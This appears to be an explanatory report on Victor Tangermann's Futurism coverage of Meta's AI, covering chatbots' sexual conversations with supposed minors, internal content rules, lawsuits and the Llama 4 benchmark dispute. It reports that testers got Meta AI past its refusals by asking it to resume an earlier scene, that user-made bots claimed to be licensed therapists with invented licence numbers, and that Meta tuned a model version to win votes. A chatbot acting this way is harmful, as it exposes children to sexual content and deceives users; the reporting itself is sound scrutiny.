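# Victor Tangermann's Coverage of Meta's AI Strategy and Chatbots

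## Who Victor Tangermann is and how the Meta articles are made

Victor Tangermann is a senior editor at Futurism, a New York news site about science and technology. Since at least April 2025, Tangermann has written critically about artificial intelligence at Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The articles cover Meta's chatbots, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's pursuit of "superintelligence", and the very large sums Meta spends on both. Most are short retellings of news that another outlet broke, with a good deal of opinion mixed in. That makes them easy to read but a little tricky to use as evidence, because a single sentence can combine a fact from Reuters with Tangermann's own opinion.

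Tangermann joined Futurism in 2017 and, according to the site's author page, has worked there in design, writing and "increasingly" editing. The page lists space exploration and advanced transportation first among Tangermann's interests, followed by the effects of generative AI on "society, policies, and democratic institutions" and "the vagaries of tech leadership". So Meta is one of many subjects for Tangermann, who is not a beat reporter with sources inside the company.

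Futurism started in 2017 on a grant from the Knight Foundation and grew out of an infographic on a Reddit forum, according to Futurism's *About Us*. The media company Recurrent Ventures owns the site, and advertising provides most of its funding. The staff promise that the owner does not interfere with what they publish. They describe the great majority of their output as news and promise readers a "gimlet-eyed perspective". Tangermann includes that perspective in his news articles about Meta rather than in separate opinion pieces. The site also does original reporting, such as Frank Landymore's story revealing that the technology site CNET was using AI to produce error-ridden articles, according to Landymore's Futurism page.

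### Meta's AI effort in outline

Meta released the first models of its Llama family in 2023. That June, Zuckerberg told staff that the company's two priorities were AI in its products, including chatbots, and the metaverse, a virtual-reality world (Fortune, 2023). The first AI characters came out that autumn, and the magazine Dazed named Kendall Jenner, Snoop Dogg and Paris Hilton among the celebrities behind them. Llama 4 followed in April 2025. In June 2025 Meta announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division that brought its AI teams together under Alexandr Wang, previously head of the start-up Scale AI. Zuckerberg set out a vision for the technology at the end of July, and Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, found the Instagram pitch for it underwhelming. Wang's first model, which was also the first in the Muse family, came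 out in April 2026, according to *朱克伯格:過去四個月 AI智能體開發並未如預期般加速* (2026) from the Hong Kong outlet Now Finance.

Meta AI is the company's general chatbot, available in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger and in its own app. An AI character, or AI persona, is a chatbot with a name, a picture and a personality. Meta made some of these, and users make others with a tool called AI Studio. Meta's own characters did not do well. When they caused an outcry in January 2025, 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook* reported that the profiles were old and many were no longer active.

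Llama is a family of open-weight language models, which means that others can download the trained parameters (the numbers a model has learned) and run the models themselves, usually under a licence. Muse is the name of both the model family that succeeded Llama and Meta's personal AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. At least one Muse model, Muse Glimmer, is open-weight. Willison (2026), who writes a blog on software and AI, thought its standard Apache 2.0 licence was an improvement on Llama's "janky" ones.

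Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability at most or all intellectual tasks. With Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence", each person would have such a system to direct toward their own goals. He contrasted this with rivals who, he said, aim at "automating all valuable work". Futurism attacked that contrast that summer, arguing that business owners would use their own superintelligence to automate other people's jobs.

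Readers need two more terms to follow the articles on money. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after paying its running costs and capital expenditure. Accountants spread the cost of a data centre over years, so a company can report healthy profits while its free cash flow shrinks.

### The articles, and who wrote which

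Six articles about Meta's AI carry Tangermann's byline:

- Late April 2025: *Zuckerberg’s AI Has Reportedly Been Horrifically Inappropriate With Children*, about sexual role-play between Meta's chatbots and minors.
- 30 or 31 October 2025: *Meta Stock Plummets as Investors Horrified at How Much Zuckerberg Is Spending*, about a fall in the share price.
- 7 July 2026: *Zuckerberg Admits That AI Is Not Working Out the Way He Imagined*, about slow progress with AI agents.
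- 28 July 2026: *Is Mark Zuckerberg Actually TRYING to Destroy Meta?*, about capital expenditure, just before the company's second-quarter results.
- 28 August 2026: *Mark Zuckerberg Had a Secret Plan to Replace Meta Staff With AI*, about a plan that, in Tangermann's account, crumbled when Meta tried to carry it out.
- 4 November 2026: *Former Meta Exec Shreds the Company's Muse AI Agent*, about Alex Stamos, once Meta's security chief, who thinks it "totally insane" to give the Muse agent one's sensitive logins.

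Zuckerberg's name is in five of the six headlines, which fits the stated interest in technology leaders. The pieces are short. Futurism lists a reading time of two or three minutes for each of the four from 2026.

Tangermann has probably written more about Meta than these six articles, but the older AI articles under the byline deal with other subjects. Futurism's page of superintelligence stories has one on Sam Altman of OpenAI and one on a paper by Google and Oxford researchers. Mind Matters, which often cites Tangermann, picked up a piece on people who used image generators to fabricate whole Instagram feeds. That piece concerns Meta's platform but not its AI. None of the six articles is mainly about Llama. The April 2025 article mentions Llama 4 in only one sentence, about the accusation that Meta had posted misleading benchmark results.

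At least four colleagues write about Meta in much the same voice, and their headlines are easy to mistake for Tangermann's. The most likely to be confused with Tangermann is Joe Wilkins, who published *It's Looking Possible That Zuckerberg Is Accidentally Committing Corporate Suicide* on 1 October 2026, two months after Tangermann asked whether Zuckerberg was destroying Meta on purpose. Wilkins also wrote *Behind the Scenes, Meta's Board Is Battling With Mark Zuckerberg*, about the directors' resistance to AI spending, and *Whistleblower Says Mark Zuckerberg Is Only Pretending to Care About Child Safety*. The whistleblower article covers the testimony of Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety engineer, and is separate from the chatbot story of April 2025. On Futurism, Wilkins describes the job as covering "the intersection of technology and power" with the help of economics, history and policy.

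Landymore covered the Muse agent before Tangermann did, in *Meta's New Muse AI Agent May Be the Creepiest Ever Released* (22 September 2026). Landymore also covered Meta's tracking of its own employees, in *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up* (June 2026). Noor Al-Sibai wrote much of the site's coverage of the superintelligence lab, including the article in which Zuckerberg "Looks Like He's Been Taken Hostage" while explaining his plans. The masthead lists the fourth colleague, Maggie Harrison Dupré, as Maggie Harrison, staff writer.

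Even when an article's byline is confirmed as Tangermann's, some of the phrasing, and possibly the headline, may be someone else's. Jon Christian, the executive editor, assigns and edits stories, and he says on Futurism that his daily work often involves "collaborating on reporting and commentary projects" under colleagues' names.

### How one article is built

A secondary report is an article built mainly on another outlet's reporting, with the writer's own framing and judgement added. Tangermann's October 2025 piece is a typical example. He took the spending forecast from CNBC, an investor's complaints from the Wall Street Journal and news of job cuts from Axios, then added the argument connecting them and phrases such as "cash bonfire". The article openly credits all three outlets, but readers have to separate their reporting from his commentary.

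The article of 7 July 2026 is a good one to practise on because its main source is a single news story. Zuckerberg spoke to employees at an internal town hall on Thursday 2 July, and Reuters heard a recording. In the resulting story, which ran in The Jerusalem Post as *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*, he acknowledged that AI agents had not progressed as quickly as he expected and that executives had misjudged the timing of a restructuring. In May Meta had laid off about 10% of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 people to AI-focused teams. Zuckerberg said that when he and his executives planned this in January and February, they were "super optimistic" about tools like Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A Meta spokesperson declined to comment.

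Tangermann's article came out five days later. Its first nine sentences deal with Zuckerberg, the agents and the layoffs, and they sort like this:

| | Sentence, in paraphrase | Kind | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zuckerberg is struggling to keep the AI team together | Judgement, worded as fact | No source named |
| 2 | Morale is hitting "rock-bottom" and Meta leans on competitors' models | Reported fact, strongly worded | Two earlier Futurism articles |
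| 3 | Even Zuckerberg now acknowledges that progress is nowhere near what he wanted | Judgement, worded as paraphrase | Reuters, loosely |
| 4 | Agents are slower than he anticipated, a "devastating revelation" after thousands of layoffs | Reported fact, then judgement | Reuters; the New York Times for the layoffs |
| 5 | Agent development "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" | Quotation | Reuters |
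| 6 | The timing was wrong, the cuts were not "clean", the plan has yet to "come to fruition" | Paraphrase with quoted fragments | Reuters |
| 7 | There is "major chaos behind the scenes" | Judgement | No source named |
| 8 | Meta is committing $145 billion to AI infrastructure this year, which could have paid many salaries | Reported fact, then judgement | No source named; Reuters has the figure |
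| 9 | Technology companies are finding it very hard to replace workers with AI | Generalisation | An earlier Futurism article, on Ford |

The long quotation in the fifth sentence matches Reuters word for word, but the paraphrases are mostly harsher than the Reuters report. Zuckerberg said that development had not *accelerated* as expected over about four months. Progress can be steady, or even fast, without accelerating, so Tangermann's "nowhere near where he wanted it to be" is a different and stronger claim. Tangermann also writes that the job cuts were not "clean" at all, where Reuters has the reorganization being not as "clean" as it could have been.

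Tangermann also changed how Reuters described Meta's spending. Reuters wrote that Meta was "projected to spend as much as $145 billion", and Tangermann wrote that it was "committing to spending" that amount. The figure was the top of a range, which Tangermann included three weeks later when he quoted a Deutsche Bank analyst who gave Meta's guidance for 2026 as $125 billion to $145 billion.

The Reuters story reports no departures from the AI team, though Tangermann describes a struggle to keep it together. It describes the transfer of those 7,000 employees into AI work and the worries about morale that followed. Tangermann may have had other reporting in mind, but a reader cannot tell which.

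Of the five links in these nine sentences, two lead to outside reporting (Reuters and the New York Times) and three to earlier Futurism stories. Publications normally link to their own archives, but this means that some of the seemingly independent evidence for Meta's decline comes from the same newsroom's earlier summaries. Anyone checking a claim may have to go back through two articles to reach the original reporting.

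### What the headline adds

The natural reading of "Zuckerberg Admits That AI Is Not Working Out the Way He Imagined" is that Zuckerberg has given up on AI in general, or at least lost faith in it, and the recording does not support that. His remark covered one kind of system, agents, over about four months. At the same meeting, he said he expected more significant benefits from Meta's AI investments within three to six months. The headline is defensible if read literally, because agents are a kind of AI, their progress did disappoint him, and "admits" is close to Reuters's "acknowledged". Tangermann narrows the claim to "AI agents in particular" in the article's fourth sentence, but "in particular" still suggests a wider disappointment that Reuters did not report.

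Other outlets reported the same news without stretching it. Wheatley (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast*, limited the claim to agents, as did The Jerusalem Post. Now Finance's headline mentioned both the agents and the four months, although its article speculated about whether Meta might abandon its own foundation models, the large general models on which AI products run. Secondary reports tend to add something, but Futurism put its addition in the headline, where more people will see it.

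Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Techbro Goal of Unemploying Everyone Not Going As Planned* (2026) then reproduced several of Tangermann's sentences under a new opening in which Zuckerberg is unhappy because AI has not caused the "mass unemployment he had hoped for". That is a blogger's sarcasm, and nothing in the Reuters story resembles it. Tangermann's own sentence structure created a subtler problem. The fourth sentence of the Futurism article begins "As Reuters reports" and continues without a break to "a devastating revelation", so when the blog quoted it out of context, Tangermann's verdict looked like a finding by Reuters.

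## AI characters and conversations with minors

Meta's 2023 celebrity characters included "Big Sis Billie", which had Kendall Jenner's face. Harrison Dupré writes in *Man Falls in Love With an AI Chatbot* that Meta dropped the celebrity faces after about a year but kept the characters. The article is about Thongbue Wongbandue, who died after setting out to meet Billie in person. Meta also gave some characters Instagram and Facebook profiles with AI-generated posts. Almost all users ignored them, and the posts stopped in spring 2024, though people could still chat with the remaining profiles.

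In late December 2024, Connor Hayes, Meta's vice president of product for generative AI, told the Financial Times that the company expected AI characters to "exist on our platforms, kind of in the same way that accounts do". People looked for such accounts, found old ones and assumed Meta had just launched them.

That belief spread quickly, but 404 Media's report showed it was wrong. Liz Sweeney, a Meta spokesperson, explained that Hayes had been describing a long-term vision, while the profiles came from a 2023 test and were managed by humans. Meta then began deleting the remaining profiles. Ma reported in *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them* (2025) that Meta's stated reason was a bug that stopped people from blocking them. Hayes did plan for users to make characters with Meta's tools, and for those characters to exist alongside ordinary profiles.

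The best-known of the old profiles was "Liv", a self-described Black queer mother whose name both Fortune and Futurism printed as "Liz". When the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah asked who had made it, the chatbot described a team of twelve with no Black members. This answer is poor evidence about Meta's staff, though many readers took it as a confession. A language model normally has no record of who built it, and the same profile had told a white friend of Attiah's that it was Italian American.

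Noor Al-Sibai, not Tangermann, wrote Futurism's January 2025 article on the deletions, *Meta Kills AI-Generated “People” Like “Proud Black Queer Momma”*. The article got the dates right but dismissed Sweeney's clarification as unilluminating, which is harsh, since it answered the question people were confused about.

### Tangermann's article of April 2025

Tangermann's own first article on Meta's AI deals with a far more serious matter. On the last weekend of April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported in *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) that Meta's chatbots would hold sexual conversations with users who gave their age as under 18, and that Meta's staff had warned about it. Tangermann retold the story within days, blaming Zuckerberg's "obsession with making bots as engaging as possible". The argument has three steps:

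1. Zuckerberg wanted chatbots that people would find as engaging as possible.
2. He pressed staff to loosen the restrictions that stood in the way.
3. Minors could use the same chatbots, so their exposure to sexual content was foreseeable.

Tangermann also covers Disney's anger that a chatbot had spoken as Princess Anna from "Frozen" in romantic scenes, part of Meta's reply, and a second scandal about bots posing as therapists. He presents Meta's release of a stand-alone AI app that same week as a sign that the company was "doubling down". The article ends with Lauren Girouard-Hallam, a University of Michigan researcher, who doubted that any "mega company" would pause to study the effects on children.

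The Journal had good evidence that Zuckerberg wanted engaging bots. Employees told the paper that in autumn 2024 he scolded managers for moving too slowly and said, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this." He also asked why bots could not use people's profile data in conversation or message them first.

The evidence that Zuckerberg loosened the restrictions was weaker. A 2023 contest at Defcon, a hacker conference, showed that Meta's chatbot was harder to provoke into misbehaving than its rivals, but also duller. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious. Meta later exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. All of this came from unnamed people familiar with the episode, so Zuckerberg's view reached readers through product managers, then staff, then reporters. Tangermann's statement that Zuckerberg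 had "personally overseen the loosening" is more certain than this evidence supports.

The Journal's reporting on the exposure of minors drew on documents as well as sources. One employee wrote in an internal note that the AI would break its own rules "within a few prompts", even after a user claimed to be 13. Staff also warned that adults would get access to sexualised characters posing as minors. Meta's guide for parents described its AI tools as available to everyone and did not mention romantic role-play.

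Tangermann left out two decisions that complicate the picture of Zuckerberg. According to the Journal, Zuckerberg at first vetoed a proposal to limit companion bots to older teenagers. Late in 2024, after senior executives joined the lobbying, he approved blocking registered teenage accounts from using characters made by other users. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards at all.

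### What the test conversations could show

Starting in January 2025, the Journal's reporters held hundreds of conversations over several months with Meta AI and user-made characters. They varied the user's supposed age, registering some accounts to 13-year-olds and opening some chats by giving an age and school grade. Meta AI often refused or changed the subject, but the reporters could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene. Companies use much the same method, called red-teaming, to look for weaknesses in their own products.

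Tangermann never mentions that these conversations were tests. The article describes a sexual conversation between a bot with John Cena's persona and "a user who identified as a 14-year-old girl", whom a reader could easily take for a real girl. The user was a tester, and the bot was Meta AI speaking in Cena's licensed voice. Tangermann's closing lines also describe "Frozen" characters in romantic role-play with underage users. The Journal reported that a bot with the voice of Kristen Bell, who plays Anna, would speak as the character when asked, but did not say that the user in that case was posing as a minor.

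Staged conversations can show that something is possible and roughly how hard it is to bring about, but not how often it happens to real teenagers. The Journal did not choose its conversations as a sample of ordinary use, and it published no count of how many turned sexual. It reported that chatbots were not yet hugely popular among Meta's three billion users, and that the people who used AI characters mostly wanted companionship.

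Meta replied that the use the Journal described was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and its spokesman referred to people who "spend hours manipulating our products". Tangermann quoted only the milder part about additional measures. He should have included the full reply, partly because it is weak. The employee wrote that the rules failed within a few prompts, not hours. Meta also had conversation logs that could have shown how often this happened, but the Journal quotes no figures from the company. Nusca (2025), in *Meta changes AI chatbots after report*, observed that Meta criticised the test without denying the behaviour.

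The therapist story came from 404 Media. According to Tangermann's summary, AI Studio routinely let users create bots that claimed to be licensed therapists. These bots made up the names of therapy businesses and licence numbers for several US states. Other user-made bots claimed to be veterinarians. The story supports the general charge that Meta released chatbots without adequate checks, but it is not evidence of whether Zuckerberg loosened the rules on romance, and nothing in Tangermann's summary is specifically about minors.

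### The rules in writing

On 14 August 2025, Reuters described "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. Global News ran the story as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Staff and contractors used the standards to judge which chatbot responses were acceptable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them. One rule allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual".

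The rule also forbade describing sexual actions to a child in role-play, as DeepLearning.AI's *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* noted, and another passage barred describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. The most explicit conversations in the Journal's tests would have broken even these standards. Meta therefore had two problems, a permissive rule and poor enforcement of the limits it did set. In April, before the Reuters document confirmed part of the permissiveness in writing, Tangermann could only point to the enforcement failures and to unnamed sources on the exemption for role-play.

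Meta's spokesman Andy Stone confirmed that the document was authentic, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Error is hard to accept as the full explanation. A stray sentence can survive review in a document that long, but the standards gave worked examples of what was and wasn't allowed, which suggests that someone had thought about where to draw the line. Meta removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them.

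Futurism's *Meta Caught Saying It’s OK for Underage Children* treated Meta's removal of the rule as a sign that the company was "trying to actively hide" an effort to hook young people. Reuters had not reported such a motive, and a company correcting a bad rule would also delete it.

Senators wrote to Meta after both investigations. Senator Blackburn's office (2025) published a letter to Zuckerberg, dated 29 April, responding to the Journal's investigation. After the Reuters story, Josh Hawley announced an investigation by the Judiciary subcommittee he chairs and asked for every version of the standards and for records of who had changed them and why (Senator Hawley's office, *Kids Deserve Protection*, 2025). In a letter dated 19 August, Senator Schatz's office (2025) asked, among other things, how long under-18s should spend with the chatbots.

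These letters mostly repeat what the press had found, except for one of 8 September, in which Markey (2025) recalled asking Zuckerberg in September 2023, as the first characters were arriving, to keep minors away from AI chatbots altogether. Because a senator had foreseen the harm, the letter supports Tangermann's claim that it was foreseeable.

### Zuckerberg's own part

Better evidence about Zuckerberg came from a lawsuit. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram and obtained internal emails and messages through the court. A filing made some of them public on 26 January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), which LexisNexis republished, quotes several of them.

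Senior Meta staff raised concerns early. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. Nick Clegg, then in charge of global policy, worried that sexual interactions could become the main way teenagers used the companions. He asked whether that was "really what we want these products to be known for", leaving aside the "inevitable societal backlash".

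What the messages attribute to Zuckerberg points in two directions:

- **February 2024, an employee's message:** he believed that Meta should block explicit conversations for "at least younger teens", and that adults should not have romances with under-18 characters.
- **20 February 2024, a meeting summary:** he wanted the policy to be "less restrictive than proposed", with an emphasis on choice and "non-censorship", and wanted to allow adults racier conversations.
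- **March 2024, messages between two employees:** he had rejected parental controls. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the AI off, and that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision".

Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing. Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking" and said that even the documents it selected showed Zuckerberg directing staff to keep explicit AIs from younger users. He has a point, but the phrase "at least younger teens" does not address 16- and 17-year-olds. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* obscured this gap by saying that Zuckerberg opposed explicit conversations with "minors".

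Together, the filing and the Journal's reporting make it fairly likely that Zuckerberg pushed for looser rules in general and rejected at least one safeguard for teenagers. Tangermann wrote something close to this in April 2025, on weaker evidence. There is no sign that Zuckerberg wanted children to have sexual conversations with chatbots, and some sign that he wanted to prevent younger children from having them. Tangermann accused him only of putting engagement first, and that charge has held up well.

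### Teenagers' access now

Meta has changed the rules for teenagers repeatedly since the Journal contacted it:

- **Spring 2025:** Meta gave registered teenage accounts a version of Meta AI that refused sexual role-play. In the Journal's last tests, users who merely stated that they were underage could often still get it. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors From Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* covered the block on user-made characters.
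- **Late August 2025:** Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss romance, self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and would limit them to characters for education and creativity. A spokesperson called these "interim changes", as The Decoder reported in *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025). The need to restrict characters again suggests that the earlier block had gaps.
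- **October 2025:** Meta announced parental controls for early 2026, including a way to turn off one-on-one AI chats, according to Ortutay (2025), in *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*. Employees had reported Zuckerberg's rejection of such controls 19 months earlier.
- **January 2026:** Meta removed teenagers' access to AI characters entirely until it had built a new version.
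- **July 2026:** Meta said it would alert parents when a teenager's AI chats suggested a risk of suicide, as ABC News reported in *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026).

Teenagers can still use Meta AI, and on 5 October 2026 Meta extended parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that parents who turn it on can see the topics their child has raised in the past seven days, but not the conversations. The default setting is "13+", and parents can choose a stricter one called Limited Content. It is unclear whether AI characters have returned for teenagers. The protections depend on Meta knowing which users are teenagers, so a child who registers as an adult may get the adult chatbot.

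### The lawsuits

New Mexico tried its case before a jury from 2 February to 24 March 2026 and before a judge from 4 to 22 May, according to New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act. At $5,000 each, the penalty came to $375 million, according to a New Mexico Department of Justice briefing.

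On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million and ordered new protections for minors, including restrictions on AI chatbots. Torrez considered the limits on chatbots' interactions with children among the most important parts of the ruling, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The decree lasts five years, The Jerusalem Post reported, but covers only New Mexico. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that Meta has no deadline for introducing the measures and said it would appeal.

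The case was about Facebook and Instagram as a whole, so the combined $942 million is a penalty for more than the chatbots. The jury's main findings concerned children's mental health and what Meta had concealed about sexual exploitation on its platforms.

On 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to a much larger settlement, under which it would pay dozens of states almost $18 billion while denying all wrongdoing, Scientific American reported. The states had sued over features that drive compulsive use of Instagram and Facebook, according to the California Attorney General. The main changes listed in *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026) are time limits, night-time blocks and stronger age checks. They include no rules for chatbots. Chatbots may be next. On the day of the settlement, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that they "pose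 a comparable concern", according to *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026).

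## From open Llama models to a superintelligence lab

Meta's chatbots ran on Llama, which Meta also let other companies download. That openness set Meta apart from OpenAI and Google for two years. Llama 4 disappointed people in April 2025, and Zuckerberg spent heavily on a new team that summer. Meta now keeps its most capable models closed. Tangermann's confirmed articles cover little of what happened in 2025. Futurism's best argument against Zuckerberg's plans came largely from a former OpenAI researcher.

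### Why Meta gave Llama away

Zuckerberg has given both idealistic and practical reasons for releasing open models. In a 2024 blog post recounted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that open source "is necessary for a positive AI future" because it spreads the benefits of AI and stops a few companies from holding all the power. He was more practical in late April 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned him about Llama 4 in *Mark Zuckerberg*. He said Meta was going to train the models anyway because it wanted particular sizes, fast enough for voice conversations in its own apps. "We build what we want, and then we open-source it," he said. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it lost few sales by giving a model away.

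He also worried that other companies shared their models only because Meta did. Google's Android had started out open and become "more and more closed", and he didn't want Meta to depend on rivals' goodwill. He wanted people to build on American models because he thinks models reflect their makers' outlook. French testers of an early Llama model had told Meta that it sounded like an American who had learned French.

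"Open-weight" is a more accurate term for Llama than "open source", which strictly means that anyone may use, change and share the software for any purpose. Llama's licence had conditions. Companies with more than 700 million users had to approach Meta first, applications had to display the words "built with Llama", and any model trained with Llama needed a name beginning with "Llama". Zuckerberg told Patel that he had heard complaints mainly from "open-source purists". He thought it reasonable that Microsoft, Amazon or Google should talk to Meta before selling a model that had cost it billions. The purists are right about the definition, though the requirement may well be reasonable.

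Patel also asked whether Meta might one day use someone else's model. Zuckerberg said that if Anthropic's Claude was better for some internal tool, the team should use it: "We don't want to fight with one hand tied behind our back." Fifteen months later, Tangermann called Meta employees' use of competitors' models "a humiliating reality check". The practice probably shows that Meta's own models were behind, but Zuckerberg had already publicly approved of it.

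### The Llama 4 benchmark dispute

Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in early April 2025. It advertised Maverick's result on LMArena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a score similar to a chess rating, and Maverick's score of 1417 put it in second place.

But Meta had earned that score with an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, not the model people could download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) followed the dispute over the next week. On 9 April LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised to please human voters. Three days later the released Maverick ranked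 32nd.

Meta denied only the more serious of critics' two accusations, that it had trained Llama 4 on test sets, the questions used to grade models. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, called this "simply not true" and said "we would never do that". He blamed the uneven quality on outside services that had not yet set the models up properly, and nothing in The Decoder's account contradicts either statement.

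The other accusation was that Meta had tuned a special version of Maverick to win votes. Zuckerberg more or less confirmed this to Patel. He said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that "could be way at the top", and that the released model had no such tuning. He concluded that many benchmarks are easy to game and that optimising too much for them had led Meta astray. His point is fair, but it was awkward for Meta because the company had just advertised the score.

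Tangermann's April 2025 article cited the dispute as a sign that Meta was struggling. It is fair to call the benchmark result "misleading", given LMArena's own complaint. The fall to 32nd is weaker evidence about the model's quality. The Decoder pointed out that scores on the site often differ only slightly, and that the older Chinese model Qwen 2.5 ranked above widely used versions of Claude. On a separate index that combined seven tests, Maverick scored above Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a few points below a model from China's DeepSeek with more than twice as many active parameters (those a model uses at any one moment).

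Llama 4's results on long texts were much worse. The website Fiction.live tested how well models understood stories of up to 120,000 tokens, or pieces of words. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6% at that length, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. Meta had advertised that Scout could handle 10 million tokens. So Tangermann was right that Meta was struggling, though the long-text results would have been better evidence than the scandal.

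### The lab and its recruits

Zuckerberg still had hopes for Behemoth, a Llama 4 model with more than two trillion parameters that he expected to be Meta's first "at the frontier". By June, Wilkins, in *Zuckerberg's Meta Just Made a Huge Investment*, was citing setbacks with Behemoth as a reason for Meta's investment in Scale AI, which labels training data. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg details Meta's superintelligence plans*.

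Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in an internal memo on 30 June 2025. Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer, and Nat Friedman, the former head of the code-hosting company GitHub, took charge of AI products and applied research. The memo named 11 researchers who had joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, thought it risky to put someone who is not a computer scientist in charge of so many AI scientists. In July Zuckerberg made Shengjia Zhao, another recruit from OpenAI, the lab's chief scientist.

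The price of the Scale stake is well established, but the pay figures are not. Goldman called the $100 million offers "rumored". Axios described packages "reportedly" worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars in some cases, and Wilkins described packages of seven to nine figures. These reports make offers of $100 million or more plausible, though none of the three outlets published a contract.

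The $1 billion figure is the least well supported. Christian, in *The AI Researchers That Mark Zuckerberg Lured to Work for Him*, wrote that payments "reportedly" reached that amount, but he described only one ten-figure offer, which the recipient turned down. Al-Sibai, also in Futurism, called the $1 billion a "signing bonus", which is a stronger claim because a signing bonus is paid just for joining, while a total package may take years to earn.

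Christian's article appeared a few months after the hiring, when the first recruits were already leaving. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight went back to OpenAI, and Rishabh Agarwal left for "a different kind of risk". The fourth person named, Chaya Nayak, was a longtime Meta product manager, not one of Zuckerberg's recruits. A Meta spokesperson told Wired that some people will always choose their current job over a new one, and Christian conceded that this was "not entirely wrong". The three recruits' departures were embarrassing, but they were a small share of a planned team of about 50.

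Al-Sibai covered the wider upheaval in the Futurism article *Zuckerberg's Huge AI Push Is Already Crumbling Into Chaos*. Citing the New York Times, Al-Sibai reported that Meta was splitting its AI division into four groups, for research, superintelligence, products and infrastructure. Al-Sibai also listed departures among longer-serving staff, including Angela Fan, who had helped build Llama and was joining OpenAI, and the research head Joelle Pineau. Pineau had left in April, two months before Zuckerberg announced the lab.

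Tangermann wrote none of these articles. These departures may have been part of the reason he wrote in July 2026, without naming a source, that Zuckerberg was struggling to keep the AI team together, though they had happened almost a year earlier.

### Personal superintelligence and the automation objection

Zuckerberg explained the lab's purpose in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter dated 30 July 2025. He described an AI that "knows us deeply" and that people would often use through smart glasses. He wrote that others in the industry believed superintelligence "should be directed centrally towards automating all valuable work".

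Futurism published two articles attacking this vision. Al-Sibai wrote the one that mocked Zuckerberg's video. The other, on the automation of jobs, has no confirmed byline, so Tangermann may or may not have written it. It largely repeats the argument of Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI earlier that year, and quotes his posts on X.

Adler reasons that if everyone gets a personal superintelligence, as Meta promises, employers will get one too. They will use it to do work that they now pay people to do, because they gain from that. Meta could forbid this, but it would then lose out to AI companies that allowed it. Meta's intentions therefore do not decide whether employers automate jobs.

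Futurism made two small but important omissions. Adler wrote that business owners would automate other people's work "if they can", but Futurism's own version left out the condition. Futurism also dropped "centrally" from Zuckerberg's description of his rivals. Zuckerberg's contrast with them was partly about who gives a superintelligence its orders, and Adler's point was that millions of separate owners could give the same order.

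Zuckerberg returned to the subject at much greater length on 10 August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words. It does not mention Adler, but it deals with most of what he said.

Zuckerberg promised free versions for billions of people, with an auction to set the price of extra computing power. Access is therefore likely to be broad but unequal, and employers will usually be able to outbid their employees, which strengthens Adler's argument.

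Zuckerberg also accepts that employers are included. He names small businesses among the people Meta will serve, and expects a few people with AI agents to run companies "at significant scale". Meta itself is the kind of employer Adler had in mind. Tangermann, citing Reuters, reported that month that Meta's executives had at first wanted to cut teams by as much as 60% and give the work to agents. The plan failed, so Adler's qualifier "if they can" was needed.

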